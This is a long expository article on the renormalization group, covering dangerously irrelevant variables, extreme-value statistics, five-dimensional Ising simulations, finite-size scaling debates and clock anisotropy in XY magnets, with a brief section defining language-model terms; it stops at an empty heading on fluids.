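# Dangerously irrelevant variables, weakest-link failure and rare fluctuations: when discarded detail decides the outcome

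## What coarse-graining discards and when that is safe

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description of a system with one that has fewer variables, usually averages. A gas of 10²³ molecules is described by its pressure, volume and temperature, and a steel beam by its length, cross-section and stiffness. *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014) describes this as systematically dropping information, and notes that physicists did it long before they had a general theory of it.

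Engineers depend on coarse-graining. The equations for the bending of beams treat steel as continuous matter with no atoms in it, and they work well enough that a bridge designer needs no quantum mechanics, even though quantum mechanics governs the bonds that hold the steel together. *Multiscale Modeling*, a chapter on explanation and emergence, begins with the puzzle of why such equations succeed. According to Batterman (2011), in *The Tyranny of Scales*, attempts to model real materials from their atoms upward have mostly failed. But averages are not always enough. A shallow scratch barely changes the weight or stiffness of a pane of glass, yet the pane breaks at the scratch, under a fraction of the load it would otherwise carry. The averages are accurate for both the bridge and the glass, but they predict only the sag of the bridge and not the breaking of the glass. The difference must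 therefore lie in how each outcome depends on what the averages leave out.

### One step of the renormalization group

The renormalization group (RG) makes this precise. In 1966, Leo Kadanoff proposed grouping the atoms of a magnet into blocks and treating each block as a single atom. He recalls in *Innovations in Statistical Physics* (2014) that almost everyone liked the idea, but nobody could finish it for six years. Kenneth Wilson then turned it into a method of calculation.

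The usual example is the Ising model. *Phase transitions above the upper critical dimension* (Berche, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a lattice with a spin s, equal to +1 or −1, at every site. Each pair of neighbours adds −J s s′ to the energy, so the energy is lower when neighbouring spins are aligned. An outside field H adds −H s for each spin, which favours one direction. Heat disrupts this alignment. In two or more dimensions, most spins line up below a critical temperature, even without a field.

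One RG step on a three-dimensional lattice divides it into cubes b sites on a side and replaces the b³ spins in each cube with one block spin, such as their average. The probability of a pattern of block spins is the sum of the probabilities of all the original patterns that produce it. The step then shrinks every length by the factor b, which gives the block lattice the original spacing so that the two can be compared. The block spins interact much as the original spins did, but with different strengths, and usually with interactions that the original lacked, such as those between second neighbours or among four spins at once. An RG step therefore turns one list of interaction strengths, called couplings, into another, and repeating it shows what the magnet looks like from further and further away.

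A list of couplings that the step leaves unchanged is a fixed point. The Ising model has a dull one at zero temperature, where order is perfect, and another at infinite temperature, where there is none. Between them lies the fixed point of the critical magnet, which looks the same at every magnification. Near a fixed point the step is almost linear, and one can choose combinations u of the couplings, each measured as a distance from the fixed point, that a step simply multiplies:

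u → bʸ u.

The exponent y is the RG eigenvalue of u. If y is positive, u grows from step to step and is relevant. If y is negative, u shrinks and is irrelevant. If y is zero, u is marginal, and smaller terms in the equation determine how it changes.

Physicists know these exponents very well for the three-dimensional Ising model. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) gives two scaling dimensions, 0.518148806 and 1.41262528. Subtracting each from 3, the dimension of space, gives y ≈ 2.48 for the magnetic field and y ≈ 1.59 for the distance from the critical temperature. *Solving the 3d Ising Model with the Conformal Bootstrap II* (2014) gives a dimension of 3.8303 for the next variable with the same symmetry as the temperature, so its y ≈ −0.83. As long as the linear rule holds, ten doublings of the length scale, a factor of 1,024, increase a small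 temperature offset about 60,000-fold and a small field about 30 million-fold, while the irrelevant variable shrinks to about a three-hundredth of its size.

The exponents measured in the laboratory follow from the same eigenvalues. If a system starts at a small relative distance t from the critical temperature, that distance grows to order one once lengths have shrunk by a factor of t^(−1/1.59), after which neighbouring blocks hardly influence each other. The correlation length, the distance over which spins influence each other, must therefore diverge as t^(−0.63). This argument doesn't depend on what the material is made of. Systems that differ only in irrelevant variables flow to the same fixed point and share its exponents, which physicists call universality. Chang and colleagues list magnets with a single preferred axis and the critical point of water among the systems that this fixed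 point describes.

Experiments agree fairly well with this. The exponent 0.63 implies, through a standard relation, that the specific heat diverges with exponent 2 − 3 × 0.63 = 0.11, and the fluid measurements compiled in *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* range from 0.1075 to 0.111. The density difference between liquid and vapour should vanish with exponent 0.326. Two experiments in the same compilation found 0.324 and 0.341, each with a stated error of 0.002, so at least one of the stated errors is too small.

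The claim that fluids and magnets share a single fixed point is very well supported but unproven. Reehorst (2026), in *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap*, proved the first rigorous bounds on the Ising exponents. They place the correlation-length exponent between 0.565 and 0.690 for every theory with certain Ising-like properties, but nobody has proved that only one such theory exists. Van Enter, Fernández and Sokal (1992), in *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations*, proved that the block-spin step can fail. In a cold Ising model, averaging over blocks can produce block spins that no reasonable energy function describes, so there is no new list of couplings. They could say little either way about the region near the critical point, where the method is most useful.

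### Adding and taking the minimum

Independent random numbers avoid these difficulties, and every step can be worked out on paper. Jona-Lasinio's *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* treats sums of them. The N = 2ⁿ numbers are drawn independently from one distribution with mean zero and variance one. Coarse-graining adds them in pairs, and rescaling divides each sum by √2. This divisor keeps the variance fixed, as *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (2010) shows, while repeatedly dividing by a larger number would shrink the distribution to a point.

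To see what happens to the shape, use cumulants. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third measures skewness, or lopsidedness. Cumulants of independent numbers add, so each pairing doubles the m-th cumulant, and the division by √2 then multiplies it by 2^(−m/2), a calculation that *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) sets out. The net factor per step is

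2^(1 − m/2).

Jona-Lasinio obtains the same factors as the eigenvalues at the fixed point, which is the Gaussian. The mean has a factor of √2, so it is relevant and one has to set it to zero by hand. The variance has a factor of 1, which makes it marginal. The skewness has a factor of 1/√2, and higher cumulants have still smaller factors. After n pairings the skewness has shrunk by a factor of 2^(−n/2), which is N^(−1/2). This is the central limit theorem in RG form. *Renormalization Group on Wiener Space* (2026) states that the Gaussian is stable only against changes that preserve the total probability, the mean and the variance.

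Now take the same kind of numbers, but keep the smaller of each pair instead of adding. Let F(x) be the chance that a single number lies below x. The smaller of two exceeds x with probability (1 − F(x))², and the smallest of N exceeds it with probability (1 − F(x))ᴺ. For large N that is nearly 1 wherever F is far below 1/N and nearly 0 wherever F is far above it, so the only stretch of the distribution that counts is the one where F is around 1/N, in the extreme lower tail. Suppose the numbers cannot fall below zero and F(x) ≈ c xᵏ close to zero. Then

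P(minimum > x) ≈ exp(−N c xᵏ),

and multiplying by 2^(1/k) after each pairing brings this to the fixed form exp(−c xᵏ). The exponent k, a property of the lower tail alone, comes through every step unchanged. Györgyi, Moloney and colleagues (2010), in *Renormalization group theory for finite-size scaling in extreme statistics*, worked out the RG for the largest of N numbers, from which the smallest follows by a change of sign. They found a whole line of fixed points, the extreme-value distributions, and the tail of the original distribution determines which of them one reaches.

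A pair of distributions shows how much the two observables can differ. Let A be the exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a long right tail. Let B be its mirror image, the distribution of 2 − x when x is drawn from A.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance of one draw | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Skewness of one draw | +2 | −2 |
| Skewness of the sum of 1,024 draws | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Average smallest of 1,024 draws | 0.001 | −5.5 |

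The discarded detail is negligible for the sum but decides the minimum, so telling A from B would take a great many sums but only one minimum. Conversely, most of the detail that sets the mean and variance hardly affects the minimum. In A, 99 per cent of the draws lie above 0.01. Replacing all of these with other numbers above 0.01 can give the mean and variance almost any value, yet it changes the smallest of 1,024 draws in fewer than one sample in 25,000.

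### What a claim of irrelevance needs

Whether a detail is irrelevant therefore depends on the observable. In *Simple Lessons from Complexity*, Goldenfeld and Kadanoff (1999) warn against modelling bulldozers with quarks and add that every good model starts from a question. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to apply RG ideas to neural networks, and they write in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that "relevance is not an absolute notion". They ask that any coarse-graining scheme specify the observables it should preserve, an error tolerance, and bounds on the influence of what it neglects.

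Even for the sum, the discarded detail can matter if the question shifts to rare, large values. For 1,024 draws from A, the Gaussian puts the chance that the sum lands more than six standard deviations above its mean at about one in a billion. The true chance is about seven in a billion, even though the skewness has fallen to 0.06. The gap is far wider when the numbers haven't been averaged first. Goldenfeld and Kadanoff point out that jumps in turbulent and chaotic systems often follow an exponential law, under which a six-standard-deviation event has a chance of 0.0025.

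A claim that a detail is irrelevant must also specify the conditions under which it holds. The Gaussian limit requires a finite variance and enough independence. Jona-Lasinio describes how the spins in a magnet at its critical point depend on each other so strongly that the fluctuations of a block grow faster than the square root of its size. The range of valid conditions can be narrow. According to *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, it is generally accepted that ionic fluids belong with the Ising model, but the window in which they behave that way may be extremely small, and outside it they show the exponents of a cruder theory that ignores fluctuations. The range can also be wider than physicists can derive. *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2023) observes that physicists can derive the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow from the kinetic theory of gases only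 at very low density, yet the equations work up to very high densities.

The *Review of Robert W. Batterman's A Middle Way* quotes a practical test from Batterman that needs no derivation: changing the molecular details of one system into those of another and seeing whether the large-scale behaviour stays the same. The test is good, but its result applies only to the details changed and the behaviour observed.

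An irrelevant variable shrinks as the system grows, but some of it remains in any finite system, so discarding it causes an error. For the sum of N draws, the error in the shape of the distribution falls as 1/√N. Györgyi and colleagues note that for extremes of distributions with Gaussian-like tails, it typically falls only as 1/ln N. Increasing N from a thousand to a million cuts the first error about thirtyfold but only halves the second.

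Detail that averaging shrinks can still decide the outcome in four ways. An observable may depend singularly on the shrinking variable, as 1/u depends on u. Standard derivations exclude this possibility by assumptions "usually left tacit", as Michael Fisher put it in a remark that Berche and colleagues quote. An observable may also depend on an extreme value, like the minimum above or the depth of the deepest scratch in a pane of glass. A rare fluctuation may carry the system over a barrier, out of a state that withstands small disturbances. Or a small error may grow over time, often exponentially, as in chaotic systems.

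### Vocabulary of language models

A language model is a program that predicts text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set by training and stay fixed while the model runs. From the weights and the tokens so far, the program computes further numbers, called activations, layer by layer. The activations differ from one text to the next. The last layer produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities. The program either samples the next token at random according to these probabilities or takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Greenspan and colleagues count tokens, weights and activations as things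 one might coarse-grain. Greedy decoding selects an extreme, so a small change in the logits affects the next token only if it closes the gap between the two highest, which is called the logit margin.

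## Dangerously irrelevant variables at a critical point

The standard example of singular dependence on a shrinking variable comes from magnets in more than four dimensions, where the RG seemed to give the wrong exponents and a much cruder theory from the 1930s gave the right ones. Michael Fisher explained why in a 1982 lecture course at Stellenbosch, which Berche and colleagues retell. One coupling shrinks under the RG, as irrelevant variables do, but the magnetization depends on it singularly, so Fisher called it dangerous. In general, a variable is dangerously irrelevant if it is irrelevant at the fixed point in question but cannot be set to zero, because some observable depends on it singularly in that limit.

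Nobody can build a five-dimensional magnet, but physicists can simulate one and know all its bulk exponents, so it makes a clean test. The mathematics also applies in lower dimensions when interactions are long-range. If the coupling between two spins a distance x apart in d dimensions falls off as 1/x^(d+σ), with σ below 2, the threshold drops from four dimensions to 2σ, according to Berche and colleagues. With σ = 0.2 the threshold is 0.4, so a one-dimensional chain of spins lies above it.

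### The free energy and its three eigenvalues

Let φ(x) be the magnetization averaged over a small block around the point x. The free energy per unit volume is

f = rφ²/2 + uφ⁴/4 + |∇φ|²/2 − hφ.

The coefficient r is proportional to the temperature minus its critical value, so it is negative below the critical temperature. The coefficient u is positive and penalizes large φ. The gradient term penalizes differences in φ between neighbouring points, and h is the external field. The field term is the only odd power of φ because flipping every spin leaves f unchanged when h is zero. Integrating f over the volume gives the total free energy F, and a profile φ(x) occurs with probability proportional to exp(−F).

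Now shrink all lengths by a factor b. A region of space then has a volume smaller by bᵈ, and every gradient becomes steeper by b. To keep the gradient term's contribution to F unchanged, one has to multiply φ by b^((d−2)/2). The other three terms keep their contributions only if their coefficients change as follows:

r → b² r,  h → b^(d/2+1) h,  u → b^(4−d) u.

The eigenvalues are therefore 2, d/2 + 1 and 4 − d. A complete RG step also sums over the waves that are too short for the new description to resolve. To lowest order, this adds a multiple of u to r, which shifts the critical temperature but does not change the eigenvalues. From here on, r means the distance from the shifted critical value.

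The fixed point is r = u = h = 0. Physicists call it Gaussian because only the quadratic gradient term remains in F, which makes exp(−F) a Gaussian. In three dimensions, u has eigenvalue +1 at this fixed point, so it grows and the magnet flows to the Ising fixed point of the previous section. In four dimensions, u is marginal. In five, its eigenvalue is −1, so ten doublings of the length scale reduce it to about a thousandth of its original value. By the usual rule, one should be able to drop u.

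### Two answers for the magnetization

Since m is the derivative of the free energy with respect to h, the rescaling gives

m(r, u) = b^(−(d−2)/2) m(b² r, b^(4−d) u)

at zero field. The factor b is arbitrary, so choose b = |r|^(−1/2), which turns the first argument into −1 below the transition. If one now drops u, what remains on the right is a power of |r| times a constant, and the exponent of the magnetization is

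β = (d − 2)/4,

or 3/4 in five dimensions.

The older theory, due to Lev Landau, ignores fluctuations and simply looks for the uniform φ with the lowest free energy. Setting the derivative of f to zero gives rφ + uφ³ = 0. Below the transition the solution is

m = (−r/u)^(1/2),

so β = 1/2 in every dimension.

Landau's answer is right above four dimensions, and the Ginzburg criterion, which Berche and colleagues give, explains why. It compares the fluctuations of the magnetization m within one correlation length ξ with the square of the magnetization. The fluctuations are proportional to the susceptibility, which measures how strongly m responds to a small field and varies as 1/|r|. The squared term, ξᵈm², varies as |r|^(1 − d/2), so the ratio of the fluctuations to this term is proportional to |r|^(d/2 − 2). In five dimensions the ratio is proportional to the square root of |r|, so fluctuations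 become negligible as the magnet approaches its critical point. In three dimensions the ratio grows, and Landau's exponents are wrong.

### Keeping the coupling

Both calculations start from the same f, so the error must lie in the step that dropped u. According to Landau's formula, m(−1, z) = z^(−1/2), which has no limit as z goes to zero. The rescaled coupling is z = u|r|^((d−4)/2). Putting it back gives

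m = |r|^((d−2)/4) × (u|r|^((d−4)/2))^(−1/2) = (|r|/u)^(1/2).

In five dimensions the exponent 3/4 loses 1/4 and becomes 1/2.

In five dimensions, with u = 1 and r = −10⁻⁴, b is 100, the rescaled coupling is 0.01, and the prefactor b^(−3/2) is 0.001. Since m(−1, 0.01) is 10, the magnetization is 0.01. Replacing m(−1, 0.01) by a constant of order one gives about 0.001, which is 10 times too small. At r = −10⁻⁸ the rescaled coupling is 0.0001, and the same replacement gives an answer 100 times too small. The error from dropping the rescaled coupling therefore grows as the coupling shrinks, whereas an ordinary irrelevant variable only adds a correction that fades away.

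If u is exactly zero, the free energy has no minimum below the transition, because r is negative there and rφ²/2 falls without limit as φ grows. The magnetization would then be infinite. Only the φ⁴ term prevents this, and it does so for any u > 0, however small. Above the transition, with no field, rφ²/2 alone keeps φ at zero, so u can safely be set to zero.

The general rule is short. Suppose an observable would vary as |r|^β₀ without the irrelevant variable, and that its scaling function diverges as u^(−κ). If y_u is the eigenvalue of u and y_r that of r, the true exponent is

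β = β₀ + κ y_u / y_r.

Here β₀ is 3/4, κ is 1/2, y_u is −1 and y_r is 2. Berche and colleagues apply the same correction to percolation, the random joining of sites into clusters. In percolation the dangerously irrelevant term is cubic, the threshold is six dimensions, and κ is 1. In seven dimensions y_u is −1/2, and the correction lowers the exponent for the size of the infinite cluster from 5/4 to 1.

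### Which quantities suffer

The magnetization isn't the only casualty. The following exponents hold for five dimensions:

| Quantity | With u dropped | Correct | Dependence on u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetization below the transition | \|r\|^(3/4) | \|r\|^(1/2) | u^(−1/2) |
| Magnetization at the critical temperature in a field h | h^(3/7) | h^(1/3) | u^(−1/3) |
| Specific heat, singular part | \|r\|^(1/2) | a finite jump | u^(−1) |
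| Susceptibility | \|r\|^(−1) | \|r\|^(−1) | none |
| Correlation length at zero field | \|r\|^(−1/2) | \|r\|^(−1/2) | none |

The susceptibility does not depend on u because u cancels. In Landau's theory it equals 1/(r + 3um²), which is 1/r above the transition, where m is zero. Below the transition, um² equals −r, so the susceptibility is 1/(2|r|). Someone who measured only the susceptibility and the zero-field correlation length would find nothing wrong with dropping u. Berche and colleagues point out one exception that textbooks rarely mention. At the critical temperature, the correlation length in a field h varies as h^(−1/3), whereas the calculation without u gives h^(−2/7).

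One relation between exponents also breaks. Hyperscaling is the statement that

νd = 2 − α,

where ν and α are the exponents with which the correlation length and the specific heat diverge. In three dimensions it is the relation that turns 0.63 into a specific-heat exponent of 0.11. The usual argument for it treats each block of size ξ as a unit that contributes an amount of order one to the total free energy. The free energy per unit volume then varies as ξ^(−d), or |r|^(νd), and differentiating it twice with respect to temperature gives the specific heat.

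In five dimensions νd is 5/2, but 2 − α is 2. Putting Landau's magnetization back into f shows why they differ. The minimum is −r²/(4u), so a block of volume ξ⁵ contributes an amount of order 1/(u|r|^(1/2)), which is one over the rescaled coupling. This grows without limit near the critical point, so the assumption that each block contributes an amount of order one fails. The relations that don't contain d still hold. For example, α + 2β + γ = 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, where γ is the susceptibility exponent. The exponents found by dropping u do satisfy hyperscaling, as Kenna and Berche (2024) note in *The enigmatic exponent ϙ and the story of finite-size scaling above the upper critical dimension*, so agreement with hyperscaling was no evidence that those exponents were right.

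Fisher blamed the tacit assumption that the scaling function has a regular limit when the irrelevant variable vanishes. In his words, as Berche and colleagues quote them, "the renormalization group framework has been preserved intact". He added that such cases, "although not common", are not truly exceptional. This seems right, but the linearized RG alone does not show which irrelevant variables are dangerous. The eigenvalue gives only the rate at which u shrinks, and the power κ came from solving Landau's theory for the magnetization with u present.

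### Simulations in five dimensions

A finite sample has no true singularity. Its susceptibility rises to a rounded peak at a pseudocritical temperature, slightly off the critical one, and physicists infer exponents from how the peak grows with sample size. Finite-size scaling normally assumes that only the ratio of the sample's side L to the bulk correlation length ξ matters. The two lengths are then comparable at the peak, so a susceptibility that varies as ξ² should have a peak that grows as L².

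The φ⁴ term changes this. Consider a sample with periodic boundaries, in which opposite faces are joined so that there is no surface, and suppose φ is uniform. At r = 0 the whole free energy is Lᵈuφ⁴/4. Thermal fluctuations make this about one, so the typical φ is (uLᵈ)^(−1/4). The susceptibility is Lᵈ times the average of φ², which gives

χ ∝ u^(−1/2) L^(d/2).

In five dimensions this is L^(5/2), and it diverges as u goes to zero because nothing else in F limits a uniform φ at r = 0. The gradient term does limit a wave of wavelength L, so the wave's susceptibility is about (L/2π)² even when u is zero.

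Édouard Brézin and Jean Zinn-Justin calculated the L^(d/2) law in 1985. That year, Kurt Binder found L^(5/2) in simulations of the five-dimensional Ising model, though with at most seven spins along a side. In *Hyperscaling above the upper critical dimension*, Berche, Kenna and Walter (2012) simulated lattices from L = 11 to L = 51, the largest with about 345 million spins. Over that range, L² grows 21-fold and L^(5/2) grows 46-fold. The measured susceptibility followed L^(5/2), both at its peak and at the bulk critical temperature, and the magnetization fell as L^(−5/4). They compared the data with the two predicted slopes instead of fitting an exponent, which is enough to choose between 2 and 5/2 but doesn't measure the exponent independently.

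Nobody disputes the result for periodic boundaries, but small samples can mislead. Wittmann and Young (2014) note in *Finite-size scaling above the upper critical dimension* that the L² term remains as a correction, smaller than the main term only by a factor of L^(−1/2), which is still one sixth at their largest size, L = 36. They tested a ratio of moments of the magnetization whose exact limiting value is known to be 0.40578. The curves for smaller samples crossed at a higher value, and only an extrapolation from larger samples agreed with the exact one. They call this a "cautionary tale" for problems where nobody knows the answer in advance.

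### How far the danger extends

Fisher's repair covers infinite systems. In 1985 Binder, Michael Nauenberg, Vladimir Privman and Peter Young extended it to finite ones by letting u change the effective eigenvalues of temperature and field to d/2 and 3d/4. They assumed that the correlation length cannot exceed the sample's side, L. But Brézin had already calculated in 1982 that with periodic boundaries the correlation length grows as L^(d/4), which is L^(5/4) in five dimensions. Jones and Young confirmed this numerically in *Finite size scaling of the correlation length above the upper critical dimension* (2005).

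Ralph Kenna, Bertrand Berche and their co-authors take the result at face value. A correlation length, in their view, is the scale of an exponential decay and not a physical object that has to fit in the box. If u can alter the free energy, it can alter the correlation length too. They introduce an exponent, written ϙ (the archaic Greek letter koppa, which Fisher suggested to them), with ξ ∝ L^ϙ for a finite sample. It equals d/4 for the Ising model above four dimensions and 1 below. Hyperscaling then becomes

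νd/ϙ = 2 − α,

which holds in five dimensions, since 5/2 divided by 5/4 is 2. In *Scaling and Finite-Size Scaling above the Upper Critical Dimension* (Kenna and Berche, 2014), they also propose a second exponent for the decay of correlations at distances comparable to the size of the sample.

Wittmann and Young limit the change to the uniform part of the magnetization. When the spin pattern is split into waves, only the uniform component acquires an average value below the transition, so only that component depends on u to stay finite. All the others should follow ordinary finite-size scaling, with a susceptibility proportional to L². Their simulations with periodic boundaries agree well with this. At the critical temperature, correlations then fall with distance x as 1/x³ until they reach a constant background of order L^(−5/2) from the uniform component, so one exponent is enough to describe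 the decay.

Much of this disagreement is about description. Simulators usually obtain the correlation length of a periodic sample from the formula

ξ = (L/2π) × (χ₀/χ₁ − 1)^(1/2),

where χ₀ is the susceptibility of the uniform component and χ₁ that of the longest wave. Both camps accept that χ₀ grows as L^(5/2) and χ₁ as L². Their ratio grows as L^(1/2), its square root as L^(1/4), and ξ therefore as L^(5/4). A measurement of L^(5/4) cannot decide between them. Berche and colleagues, in 2022, agreed that the non-uniform waves escape the influence of u.

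The revised hyperscaling relation is also weaker than it looks. Because ϙ is d/4, the dimension cancels and the relation reduces to 4ν = 2 − α. An anonymous referee called the new notation a "gimmick", but Kenna and Berche deny that it is cosmetic. They point to its basis in the RG and to the role of ϙ in finite samples. Langheld, Koziol and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling at quantum phase transitions above the upper critical dimension*, extended the scheme to phase transitions driven by quantum fluctuations, so it is evidently useful.

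Mathematical work favours Wittmann and Young's view of the second decay exponent. *High-dimensional near-critical percolation and the torus plateau* (2021) shows that the probability that two points in a periodic box are connected levels off at large distances to a nearly constant background, which has no decay exponent of its own. *The torus plateau for the high-dimensional Ising model* (2024) studies the same question for the Ising model above four dimensions.

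### Samples with a surface

Free boundaries, which leave the outer spins without neighbours on one side, caused a longer argument. Per Håkan Lundow and Klas Markström simulated such samples at the bulk critical temperature and found that the susceptibility grew as L², not L^(5/2). Berche, Kenna and Walter objected that samples of up to 24 spins a side are hardly five-dimensional, because even at L = 24 only 65 per cent of the sites lie in the interior. Reaching 99 per cent would take a side of about 1,000. They simulated samples up to L = 40 and averaged only over the inner half of each side. They found that the peak susceptibility grew as L^(5/2). At the bulk critical temperature the exponent was 1.92, or 1.71 with all sites included, and they concluded that L² had no support there either.

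Lundow and Markström later contradicted that conclusion with data for systems up to L = 160, about 100 billion spins. Their data fitted 0.817L² plus a small correction. Honchar, Berche and colleagues accept these data as more reliable in *When correlations exceed system size* (2023) and attribute the earlier discrepancy to boundary effects.

Wittmann and Young had explained how both powers can be right. A free surface lowers the temperature of the peak by an amount proportional to L^(−2), while the width of the peak shrinks faster, as L^(−5/2). The bulk critical temperature therefore lies further and further outside the peak, measured in peak widths. Out there the susceptibility is inversely proportional to the distance from the peak, and the inverse of L^(−2) is L². Their fits with free boundaries agree with this account:

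| Quantity | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the peak | 2 | 2.004 ± 0.010 |
| Width of the peak | 5/2 | 2.50 ± 0.03 |
| Susceptibility at the pseudocritical temperature | 5/2 | 2.56 ± 0.04 |
| Susceptibility at the bulk critical temperature | 2 | 1.97 ± 0.06 |

The last figure depends on the fit. A simpler fit gave 1.89 ± 0.02, well below 2, but the L² law for free boundaries has a rigorous proof. So u is dangerous at the peak but not at the bulk critical temperature, where a sample with free surfaces is still effectively disordered.

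Honchar and colleagues regard the magnetization as the better test at the bulk critical temperature. It would fall as 1/L with Landau's exponents and as L^(−3/2) with those of the Gaussian fixed point. Lundow and Markström's data agree with L^(−3/2), but Honchar and colleagues note that Lundow and Markström assumed this exponent in their fit instead of estimating it. The test is also not fully independent of the susceptibility χ, because the typical magnetization in a disordered sample is the square root of χ/L⁵, so χ proportional to L² already implies L^(−3/2).

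Cutting a periodic sample open along just one of its five directions removes only one bond in 250 at L = 50. Yet the cut changes the growth of the susceptibility from L^(5/2) to L², according to a result of Lundow's that Berche and colleagues quote.

Some measurements remain unexplained. At the bulk critical temperature with free boundaries, Lundow and Markström found that the specific heat approaches its limit as L^(−1/3). Berche and colleagues tried four scaling schemes, with and without u, and none gives this power. They warn that large non-singular contributions make the specific heat hard to analyse, so the fitted power may be wrong.

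*Universality Diagram of Phase Transitions in Long-range Statistical Systems* (2025) describes the coexistence of two kinds of scaling as a defining feature of critical behaviour above the threshold dimension. One set of exponents belongs to the Gaussian fixed point and the other to the complete graph, a model in which every spin interacts equally with every other. At the threshold dimension the two sets coincide, and logarithms of the system size appear as corrections. For the Ising model in four dimensions, the shared eigenvalues are 2 for temperature and 3 for field.

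The threshold also depends on what one observes. One can describe the Ising model through clusters, made by randomly joining neighbouring aligned spins with a suitable probability. *One-arm exponents of the high-dimensional Ising model* (2025) confirms that the threshold for this cluster description, known as the FK-Ising model, is six dimensions, whereas for the spins it is four. In five dimensions, therefore, the magnetization has Landau's exponents, but the clusters are still below their threshold.

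## Small terms with lasting effects in magnets, fluids and thin shells

A shrinking term can determine the direction of the magnetization in real three-dimensional magnets, just as the shrinking φ⁴ coupling determines its size in five dimensions.

### Magnets with favoured directions

The XY model has an arrow at every site of a lattice, and each arrow can point anywhere in a plane. Two neighbours at angles θ and θ′ add −cos(θ − θ′) to the energy, so they tend to line up, but no shared direction has lower energy than another. In a real crystal, the arrangement of the atoms usually favours some directions. Adding a clock term, −g cos(qθ), at each site models this by favouring q equally spaced directions, like the hours on a dial.

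In three dimensions, a weak clock term is irrelevant at the transition if q is four or more. A description that omits it gives the right critical exponents. Below the critical temperature, however, it predicts a magnetization that can point in any direction and turns at the slightest push. Let m be the magnetization, and let −g cos(qθ) now stand for the clock energy per unit volume when the magnetization points at angle θ. Near the favoured direction θ = 0, this energy rises as gq²θ²/2. A weak sideways field H lowers the energy by Hmθ, so the magnetization turns until θ = Hm/(gq²). Its sideways susceptibility is therefore

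χ = m²/(gq²),

which diverges as g goes to zero. This singularity makes g dangerously irrelevant.

The clock term also introduces a second length. At the scale of the correlation length ξ, it has shrunk to about gξ^(−|y|), where y is its RG eigenvalue. Beyond that scale the arrows are already ordered, and the clock term competes only with the cost of turning their direction gradually. A turn spread over a distance ℓ costs about (ξ/ℓ)² per region of size ξ. The clock term wins once ℓ exceeds

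ξ′ ≈ g^(−1/2) ξ^(1 + |y|/2).

*Relaxation Critical Dynamics with Emergent Symmetry* (2023) gives the same relation. At lengths between ξ and ξ′, the magnet is ordered but seems to have no favoured directions. According to *Quantum criticality with two length scales* (2016), ξ′ is also the thickness of the wall between two regions ordered along different favoured directions.

Shao, Guo and Sandvik (2019), in *Monte Carlo Renormalization Flows in the Space of Relevant and Irrelevant Operators*, tested this by simulation. They tracked the average of cos(qΘ), where Θ is the direction of the whole sample's magnetization. The average is 0 if all directions are equally likely and 1 if only the favoured ones occur. At the critical temperature it fell as a power of the sample's side L, which gave the eigenvalues directly:

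| q | Eigenvalue y | Fraction of the clock term left after ten doublings of length |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.114 ± 0.002 | 0.45 |
| 5 | −1.27 ± 0.01 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | −2.55 ± 0.06 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

For q = 6 they used the strongest possible clock term, which allows each arrow only six directions, but large samples at the critical temperature still showed no favoured direction. The case of four directions is different because restricting the arrows to exactly four turns the model into two independent Ising models. The four-direction clock term is therefore irrelevant only if it is weak enough, and even then it fades slowly. *Z4-symmetric perturbations to the XY model from functional renormalization* (2022) compares this term's |y| of about 0.1 with about 0.8 for the leading correction that treats all directions alike.

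Below the critical temperature, the six-direction samples changed in two stages as their size L grew. The magnetization first settled to a steady size while its direction Θ remained free, and the average of cos(6Θ) rose towards 1 only in much larger samples. The sample size ξ′ at which this average passed a fixed value grew as t^(−1.52 ± 0.04), where t is the distance below the critical temperature. The correlation length ξ grows as t^(−0.67), so a tenfold increase in ξ makes ξ′ about 180 times longer. Measurements on samples smaller than ξ′ do not reveal that the magnetization settles into one of six directions in larger samples.

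The relation above predicts an exponent of 0.67 × (1 + 2.55/2) = 1.53, which agrees well with the simulation. *Emergence of U(1) symmetry in the 3D XY model with Zq anisotropy* (Lou, Sandvik and Balents, 2007) had used samples of up to 32 sites a side and a relation with |y|/3 in place of |y|/2, which would give 1.24. The newer result clearly favours |y|/2, but it comes from temperatures more than 11 per cent below the transition, where corrections to the power law may be significant. Shao and colleagues also warn that the factor of 2 may not hold in other systems.

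Temperature can be dangerously irrelevant. In the random-field Ising model, each spin feels a fixed local field that varies randomly from site to site. At the transition, coarse-graining keeps the ratio of these fields to the coupling between spins fixed, as *Random field Ising model* (2011) explains. The temperature shrinks relative to both as ℓ^(−θ), where ℓ is the length scale and θ is an exponent, so the fixed point lies at zero temperature. But the probability of a spin pattern depends on its energy divided by the temperature, and that ratio diverges. According to *Theory of the Random Field Ising Model*, the free energy of a region of size ξ therefore grows as ξ^θ instead of staying near the thermal energy. Dividing by the volume ξᵈ changes hyperscaling to ν(d − θ) = 2 − α, the form given in *Non-Perturbative Functional Renormalization Group for Random Field Models and Related Disordered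 Systems* (2007). *Numerical study of the random field Ising model at zero and positive temperature* cites accepted values in three dimensions of about 1.5 for θ and 1.1 to 1.4 for ν. These put α between −0.1 and 0.35, whereas ordinary hyperscaling would put it between −2.2 and −1.3. Some simulations have found α well below zero, so the numerical support is mixed. Physicists also disagree about whether θ is an independent exponent or follows from the others, which *Critical scaling in random-field systems* (2013) examines.

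### Fluids with very little viscosity

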